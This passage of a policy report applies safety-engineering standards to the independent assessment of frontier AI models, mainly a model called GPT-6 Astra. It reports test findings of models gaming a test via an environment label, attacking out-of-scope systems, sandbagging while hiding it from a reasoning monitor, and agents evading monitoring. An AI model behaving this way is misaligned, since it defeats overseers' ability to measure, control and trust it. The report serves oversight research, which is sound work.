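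Nine judge models marked written answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since accurate models tend to resemble an accurate judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks weakened but still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the small Qwen model scored lower than the Llama model on the multiple-choice version (41% against 51%).

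Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and questions with known answers, so their results don't show how large the overlap would be when a 2026 model reviews another model's safety-critical code. But if the trend has continued, shared mistakes are now a bigger problem.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

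Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above other models'. It is hard to measure because the model's own output may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points to earlier research showing that simple comparisons can confuse self-preference with a real difference in quality.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a study of medical answers, holds the answer fixed by comparing how a judge ranks its own answer with how a panel of outside judges ranks the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did.

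The study also tested some likely remedies. Removing the marking criteria left the bias in place for seven of the eight judges, so the criteria were not the cause. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, which suggests that hiding the names is a poor safeguard. Judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own answers, so replacing a model with another from the same family gains almost nothing for this kind of work.

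A panel of AI judges helps less than its size suggests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) explains that averaging several judges reduces random variation but not a bias they all share. When its four judge models rated how wordy some answers were, their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the length of the text, compared with 0.44 for human raters. A fifth judge model would probably have given similar ratings to the other four.

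### The case for automated verifiers, and against

The best argument for automated verifiers is that they can check far more actions than people can. In August 2026, Anthropic ran about 30,000 AI agents at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor examined every action before it took effect. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the monitor made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000. At ten seconds per decision, reading them all would have taken about 17,000 people working full time. Anthropic's staff see about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week.

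A developer can afford to run an automated check after every change. A model also has no salary or promotion to lose, whereas some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA worried about what would happen if they reported being put under pressure. A model would also have opened BAE's reports on the Nimrod, which QinetiQ's staff did not.

An AI checker has no career to protect, but the developer can still pressure it through direct control. The developer can reword the instructions until the objections stop, or run the review five times and file the most favourable result. A human reviewer whose manager did this could report it.

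An AI verifier also lacks authority of its own. Anthropic's monitor can block an action, which most outside evaluators cannot do, but Anthropic gave it that power and can take it away. A model cannot insist on a correction from the company that runs it the way quality assurance staff can under DO-178C, so someone with a protected position has to receive its findings and act on them.

A small case from METR, an outside evaluator, shows a sensible use of a model as a checker. Kwa (2026) estimated from the volume of Anthropic's code how much AI had sped up the company's researchers, and disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics but a second person had not. A model may well be good at finding algebra mistakes, even in an analysis of the company that made it. The more important doubts were about the assumptions, which some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with.

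### What it would take to qualify a model as a tool

DO-330, the companion standard to DO-178C on tool qualification, offers a way to test whether a model deserves this kind of trust. At level A, a model that only reports problems in the filter would need TQL-5, the least strict qualification level. It would need TQL-4 if its clean reports also justified cutting other checks. A model that rewrites the filter without anyone reviewing the change would need TQL-1, the strictest level.

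TQL-5 could suit a language model because assessors treat the tool largely as a closed box. The strictest levels require close scrutiny of how the makers specified, built and verified the tool. A language model would probably fail at those levels because its behaviour comes from training, not from a design that a reviewer could trace line by line. So a developer might qualify a model that reports faults, but should have a person review any fix it writes.

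Even at TQL-5, the evidence would have to support a claim specific enough to test, such as "flags any code that lets an agent reach an unapproved address" rather than "finds security flaws". The qualification should cover one version of the model with fixed instructions and settings, and the developer should repeat the tests when any of these change. Because a model can give different answers to the same input, each test also needs several runs.

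Suppose the model must miss no more than 10% of faults, about as many as a good human reviewer might miss. If it finds 29 representative faults in a row, the developer can be 95% confident that it meets this requirement. A 1% limit would require 299 in a row.

The choice of faults matters more than their number. Tool qualification does not cover whether the tool's errors coincide with the author's. This omission is usually harmless for a conventional tool, because a program that searches for unset variables does not misread requirements as programmers do. When a model checks another model's code, qualification should also require test faults that the authoring model made and missed, and that people later found by other means. Testing on these faults measures *s* directly. Human reviewers should attempt the same set, because the clause on tools calls for equivalence to a human check. Somebody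 outside the company should hold the set so that the developer can't train on it.

This evidence would still not cover deliberate deception. A capable model might write code or comments that mislead a checker, and past faults reveal little about that risk because ordinary faults, such as unset variables, are not designed to evade detection. Testers would have to attack the checker deliberately. Butler and Finelli's warning also applies, since no feasible number of test faults could justify relying on a model as the only checker where a single miss might be catastrophic.

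### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

Anthropic already publishes a figure that depends on this kind of check. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces the R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI collaborates under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

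Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. In the terms used here, the checker is at best a sister of the model whose work it rates, and the developer controls both.

An error could go in either direction. Self-preference might lead a Claude model to give Claude too much credit, though the studies measured preferences between answers, not the division of credit for a task. The records could also mislead any rater. If an engineer corrects Claude's plan twice in conversation but writes only the first instruction in Slack, the task will look like AL4 when it was AL3. A competitor's model reading the same records would make the same mistake, and a rater could discover it only by asking the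 engineer.

The rise in the share of work Claude is rated as leading is more believable than the share itself. If the raters wrongly count one in five collaborative tasks as "leads", and Claude really led 10% of the work in August and collaborated on 80%, the reported share would be 26%. But the same error would also have pushed February's figure well above 1%, unless Claude collaborated on very little of the work then. A constant error therefore cannot easily explain the whole rise, provided that the same model rated both months with the same instructions.

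Outside evaluators could settle much of this by drawing a few hundred tasks at random, interviewing the people who worked on them and rating the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic plans to let such evaluators monitor the index.

METR, an outside evaluator, examined a closely related question in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was responsible for much of the change, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers can't check the estimate.

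METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could have had a model review the same section in minutes, but if the model had raised that doubt, the company could have kept it private.

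## Applying the three gradings to a frontier AI model

Only some checks on a frontier model need an outside assessor such as METR. The three standards specify which checks need independence and how much.

| | IEC 61508 | EN 50129 | DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the grade | The worst consequence of a failure or, for design work, the SIL. Novelty can raise the middle grades | The SIL | The worst aircraft failure the software could contribute to |
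| What the standard grades | The assessment, by how separate the assessor is from the developers | The roles inside the project | Each objective |
| Strictest demand | An independent organization, which can be an in-house unit with its own management and resources | The validator does not report to the project manager. The assessor is outside the project team at every SIL | Someone other than the author checks 30 of the 71 objectives |
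| Who accepts the assessor | The assessor and the managers responsible for that phase, when they approve the assessment plan | The railway duty holder, unless the assessor already has acceptance under the law | Nobody accepts individual checkers. The certification authority agrees the plan and reviews the evidence |

### What each standard would require for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after confirming that the model belonged in the Critical tier for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that tier if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

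OpenAI's experts tested this by supervising Astra without giving it any ideas. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

None of the three standards was written for models like Astra. The requirements derived below are this report's own, and nobody has imposed them on OpenAI.

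An analyst using IEC 61508 would start with the worst consequence of a failure. OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios include the disruption of critical infrastructure and an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system. If such an attack could kill very many people, the standard's minimum is assessment by an independent organization. The minimum would be the same if the attack could kill only several people, because Astra is novel.

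The assessment would also have to come before the hazard is present. OpenAI recognizes that a model like Astra could cause harm during development by acting without authorization, so the assessors should finish before staff let Astra use tools inside the company. The Safety Advisory Group could not be the assessor, because its members work for the executives who make the decision.

EN 50129 would require OpenAI to separate the roles of designer, verifier and validator. The designers would be the researchers who train Astra and the engineers who build its safeguards. A verifier would check each step of their work, and a validator would test the finished product as customers will use it. At the highest grades, the validator could not report to the manager in charge of the release.

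The assessor could be an OpenAI employee if the duty holder accepted the choice. On a railway, the duty holder is usually the supplier's customer. But OpenAI both builds and runs Astra, so it would be accepting its own assessor. The rule would protect the public only if a government body took the duty holder's place.

Under EN 50129, OpenAI would also have to hand over its application conditions formally. For example, Astra has a monitor that can pause a conversation when the model seems to be acting without permission. If a customer's software sends requests that the monitor cannot link into one conversation, it can send an alert but cannot pause anything automatically. Someone at the customer's company has to act on the alert, just as someone at Buncefield had to fit the padlock. OpenAI would have to name that person's role and make sure the customer had accepted the task.

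DO-178C would treat software that could contribute to a catastrophe as level A. Someone other than the author would have to check many of the individual results, and a researcher who trained Astra to refuse harmful requests could not write the tests of whether that training worked. OpenAI did something similar with its fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Half of them came from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use to produce training data. This separates the tests from the training, but the same people may have worked on both.

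### What OpenAI did

The table compares the derived requirements with OpenAI's account of the release.

| Standard | Requirement derived for Astra | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | An independent organization judges all the safety evidence before Astra uses tools inside OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decided. Outside bodies tested parts of the system |
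| EN 50129 | The people who test the finished product do not report to the manager in charge of the release | Four private firms attacked the safeguards, so some of this testing was outside the company |
| EN 50129 | Someone outside the developer accepts the assessor | The Safety Advisory Group acted as the assessor, and it is part of OpenAI |
| DO-178C | Someone other than the author checks the results | Outside bodies ran their own tests of Astra's hacking skills, biological knowledge, alignment and monitoring |
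| DO-178C | A public authority agrees the plan and reviews the evidence | OpenAI did not need an authority's approval |

OpenAI therefore had a good deal of outside testing but no outside assessment, because nobody outside the company had to decide whether the evidence as a whole showed that Astra was safe enough.

The outside tests were still valuable. OpenAI had placed decoy systems next to very difficult hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the decoys instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute then wrote a different simulation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked simulated software projects outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%). More explicit instructions reduced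 this to 2 of 500.

Astra often considered that the simulation might not be real, so it may behave better in practice. But OpenAI's decoy test alone would have given readers a much more reassuring picture. The institute's test shows why it is useful to have a second team test with different assumptions, even when the first team reports its results honestly.

The outside evidence on hacking ability was less alarming than OpenAI's own. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. To its credit, OpenAI did not use that result to argue for a lower tier.

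Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also found a serious fault in OpenAI's internal monitoring system before the release, when they examined it between 21 July and 11 August. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the faults that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The monitor for Astra's customers is based on the internal system, so an assessor would have wanted to test the fixes before accepting the customer monitor.

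In November, OpenAI's arrangements moved closer to assessment. thezvi quotes four claims that Apollo Research is to judge, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers. To judge a claim, Apollo must decide whether the evidence for it is sufficient, a decision it would not have to make if it were only running a test.

### A tier describes a capability, not a function

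A SIL sets a target failure rate for one safety function. OpenAI's Critical tier describes what a model can do in general, so there is no single function whose failure rate an engineer could compare with a SIL target.

Even Astra's safeguards are hard to put on the SIL scale. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyberattack jailbreaks, so 8.5% got past this layer. For a function needed less than once a year, that failure rate would fall within SIL 1. But attackers may try many times an hour. At 100 such attempts an hour, the model would fail 8.5 times, which is 850,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

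This comparison exaggerates the danger, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts, other safeguards back up the model's refusals, and one harmful answer rarely completes an attack. Still, the gap is too large for any plausible correction to put the refusals alone in the SIL range. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, notes that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, far short of what SILs require. Failure rates may also rise on unfamiliar inputs, so *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) argues for testing AI on data unlike its training data before relating its performance to a SIL.

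Treating the tier as a measure of consequence avoids this problem. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that analysts can set a SIL for an AI system without looking inside it, because the SIL depends mainly on what happens if the system fails and on whether other measures reduce the risk. An assistance system that a person can always override would normally need no SIL, but a robot that gives patients medicine would need one.

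For Astra, the safety function could be "stop users without special permission from obtaining a working attack on an unknown flaw". The Critical tier then indicates how bad a failure of that function could be. IEC 61508 grades many assessments by consequence alone, without a SIL. It is therefore reasonable to use a model's tier to decide how independent the assessor should be, though calling a Critical model "SIL 4" would be wrong.

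### The developer sets its own tier

If a developer puts a model in too low a tier, the checks that depend on the tier will be too weak. Boeing's classification of MCAS had this effect. OpenAI made the first judgement of Astra's tier itself. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company concluded on 6 August, from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, that it could not rule out the Critical tier.

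That decision was cautious, so Astra's biology tier is a better example of the difficulty. OpenAI retired two of its three tests for the Critical tier in biology and added three new ones. It set the thresholds for the new tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that this was hard. Astra fell short on all four current tests, so OpenAI left it in the High tier.

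OpenAI had good reasons for retiring the old tests. In one of them, some versions of the model had used a label in the test environment to work out how many answers were correct. But the company chose the tests, set the thresholds and judged the result. SecureBio tested Astra's knowledge and refusals and recorded its highest scores so far on two virology tests. An assessor would also have had to judge whether OpenAI had set the Critical threshold correctly.

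The model itself could also distort the result. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that covertly tried to underperform.

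IEC 61508 suggests a remedy, since it grades the independence required for early assessments by consequence, before anyone has set a SIL. A developer could likewise presume, before testing, that any model stronger than its predecessors might belong in the next tier up. An outside organization would then have to agree before the model could be placed in the lower tier, so the independence required for the check would no longer depend on the tier being checked.

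This would not solve the problem of a model that hides its abilities, because such a model could deceive outsiders too. But outsiders with access to training records would have evidence beyond the test scores. The presumption would also be most burdensome when developers release many slightly stronger models, which is common in this industry.

### Almost every frontier model is new

At its middle grades, IEC 61508 requires a more independent assessor for a new or complex design. Frontier models are new and complex almost by definition. If novelty always required an assessor from an outside organization, nearly all of them would need one, and the grades would rarely distinguish between models.

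But developers also release models that are not very new in this sense. On 22 September, less than three weeks after Astra, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It gave both the same tier for cyberattacks and biology (High) and the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. It did not run separate Critical-tier biology tests on Luna, because Luna scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on every High-tier biology test.

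So novelty would separate Astra from Luna, even though they belong to the same family. Novelty is best judged against models that assessors have already examined. A weaker model with familiar safeguards needs less scrutiny than one that can do something no earlier model could.

The developer should not be the only one to make that comparison, as the certification of the 737 MAX showed. Luna's lower test scores are good evidence that it is less capable, but not that its safeguards work equally well. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's high scores for resisting jailbreaks may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests.

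A regulator could also respond to novelty by requiring longer tests in service instead of changing the assessor. EN 50129 allows such tests for new systems, and OpenAI's gradual rollout of Astra's advanced hacking abilities, starting with a small group of testers, is a similar precaution. Staged testing works better against misuse by customers than against harm Astra might cause inside OpenAI before anyone outside has access.

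### Few outsiders have the competence and access

An outside organization is useful only if it understands the model and can see the evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that evaluations of frontier AI are expensive and technically complex, and often depend on access that only the developer can give. Risk management standards call for independent review but offer limited guidance on how to obtain it.

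Astra's testers had limited time. Apollo had three days, with only two days of high-volume access to a version whose reasoning it could read. In 41–51% of samples, depending on the setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore said that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The UK AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of how well monitors would work when Astra acts as an agent.

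Small teams can find important problems if they have good access. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system, and they found a fault in about three weeks. The researchers had an escort on site and used company devices that never left the premises, which reduced the risk that trade secrets would reach competitors.

Access to documents can also help. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found important gaps in Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend).

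The shortage of assessors is a reason to use them selectively rather than give up on independence. A developer's own staff can repeat routine tests, while outsiders concentrate on the judgements that insiders have the strongest incentives to get wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends using several organizations when a single organization lacks the necessary expertise. Someone would then have to take responsibility for the overall conclusion, because otherwise each organization might assume that another had covered the difficult part.

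### AI Assurance Levels

The most developed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), grades the audit itself. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | Independence | Estimated cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, from outside, with some internal information | Auditors disclose conflicts of interest | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
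| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Parts of the model's internals, safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | Accredited auditors with several sources of income, cooling-off periods and disclosed terms | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, staff and decisions | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the developer. An oversight body reads the full reports | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
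| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several separately selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are very rough estimates, and the dates for the two higher levels assume significant investment. At AAL-1, auditors accept much of what the company tells them, while at AAL-4 they should be able to detect deliberate deception by a well-resourced company. The audit covers the company as well as its models, because a safe product does not help much if someone can steal an unprotected copy.

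A large developer seems able to afford independent assessment, though finding the assessors would probably be harder than paying them. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours on high-end chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, this would cost $400,000, about the same as an AAL-1 audit.

An AAL describes how much an audit can establish, whereas a degree of independence under IEC 61508 determines who may do an assessment, given the possible harm. The AALs also combine depth with independence. An auditor who could see everything at OpenAI but took a fee from the company would meet AAL-3's access requirements but fail its payment requirement.

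The checks on Astra do not fit neatly into one level. Apollo's three-day check was much shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit. METR and Redwood's review lasted about as long as a short AAL-1 audit, but their access to internal code and staff was closer to AAL-2.

Brundage and colleagues recommend at least AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They do not settle which models need the higher levels. Because the recommendation depends on how advanced the company is, OpenAI would have the same goal for Luna as for Astra. Some of the coauthors work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo, and so have an interest in demand for such work. Their proposal is still useful because it requires auditors to state what the audit could not have detected.

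### Compliance reviews and SILs for AI

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower check, in which an outside reviewer would determine whether a company follows its own safety framework. In functional safety terms, this compliance review is an audit. A separate "adequacy review" would assess whether the framework is good enough.

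The paper describes three versions. In the simplest, a large accounting firm looks at public documents and organization charts, and the company doesn't have to delay any work if the firm finds a violation. A more ambitious version adds an AI evaluation firm, staff interviews and internal reports. In the most comprehensive, accountants and subject experts also examine the company's technical systems. In the last two versions, a violation in a key area delays some of the company's work until it complies.

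In the paper, the company chooses the version, regardless of how dangerous its models are. But splitting the work between accountants and specialists is a good idea. Accountants know how to check whether people followed a procedure, so scarce AI experts could spend their time on questions only they can answer.

OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August, so a reviewer of Astra who arrived that month would have had to decide whether to judge the company by the old rules or the new ones. Homewood and colleagues also warn that reviewers create security risks, citing a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

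Other researchers have proposed borrowing SILs themselves. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) recommends the usual engineering sequence, in which analysts identify hazards, define a safety function for each hazard that needs one, and give that function a target SIL. Developers then use more rigorous methods for higher targets. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that developers' capability levels could play a similar role to SILs and presents this as a promising research direction, despite long-standing reservations about SILs.

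These ideas concern how dependable a safeguard must be, so they would complement a grading of assessors. A dependability target would also give the assessor a definite standard to judge the safeguard against. At present, OpenAI's leadership decides when safeguards are sufficient.

### A candidate grading

The table below combines the useful parts of the three standards. Like the Astra derivation, it is original to this reference. The low tier contains models below OpenAI's High threshold, the middle tier corresponds to High, and the top tier to Critical. "Person", "department" and "organization" have their IEC 61508 meanings, and a "stronger" model is one more capable than any that outsiders have assessed.

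| Task | Low tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the tier | Organization for a stronger model, otherwise a person. A tier that is too low weakens every later check | Organization for a stronger model, otherwise a department. The developer saves time and money by avoiding the top tier | Department. There is no higher tier to miss |
| Testing capability | Person. A colleague can repeat the tests and catch honest mistakes | Department. The results can delay a release, so the testers need a different manager | Organization. Outsiders may try attacks that the developer's staff would not think of |
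| Checking safeguards | Person. A failure would do limited harm | Department for familiar safeguards, organization for new ones. Past use has tested the familiar ones | Organization, which also tests any repairs. One missed fault could be catastrophic |
| Judging the safety case | Person. The case mainly has to show that the model needs few safeguards | Organization. Many people could die, and no measured failure rate supports the judgement | Organization accepted by a public body and not paid by the developer. Otherwise the developer would be choosing its own judge |

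The required independence rises with the tier in every row except the first. In that row, the tier is the one the developer proposes, and the greatest danger is that it is too low. A developer that rates its model Critical must pay for stronger safeguards, so there is less need for an outsider to confirm that rating, even though the developer might enjoy the publicity.

The grading applies separately to each kind of risk. Astra would be in the top tier for cyberattacks and the middle tier for biology. An OpenAI department with its own management could therefore have confirmed the cyberattack tier, while an outside organization would have had to agree that Astra was not Critical in biology. Scarce experts would then work on the decision that OpenAI had more reason to get wrong.

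For cyberattacks, outsiders would also have tested Astra's capabilities and safeguards, as several actually did. One of them would have checked OpenAI's repairs to the monitoring system. A separate organization acceptable to a public body would then have judged the whole safety case before staff used Astra with tools.

Luna would need much less outside assessment. It was weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol on the High-tier biology tests, so a department could confirm its biology tier if outsiders had assessed Sol. A department could also test Luna's capabilities and familiar safeguards. An outside organization would still judge the safety case, but could concentrate on what had changed since GPT-5.6.

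The middle tier requires an outside judge because of the possible consequences, even though it covers models that are already common. If a High-tier model helped someone make a known biological weapon, very many people could die, and IEC 61508 would require an independent organization to assess a system with that consequence. An in-house unit could do the work if its management and budget were separate, which would reduce the demand for outside assessors.

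Someone who accepted every cell could still object that nobody knows how to judge the safety case of a top-tier model. An IEC 61508 assessor can compare a shutdown system with decades of engineering practice and a list of recognized techniques, but there is no equivalent for Astra. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* attributes the gaps its reviewers found to the state of the field, not to Google DeepMind in particular. An outside organization's approval could then mislead people into thinking experts know more than they do.

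This objection is largely right about what an approval would mean today, but it is a less convincing reason to leave the decision to the developer. An assessor who cannot tell whether a model is safe enough can say so publicly and recommend against release, while a developer facing the same uncertainty has billions of dollars at stake. But if assessors did this for every top-tier model, developers would have to stop releasing such models or start ignoring the assessors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes referring serious concerns to a government body when a company's board has failed to deal with them, but that would settle the matter only if that body had the power to stop a release.
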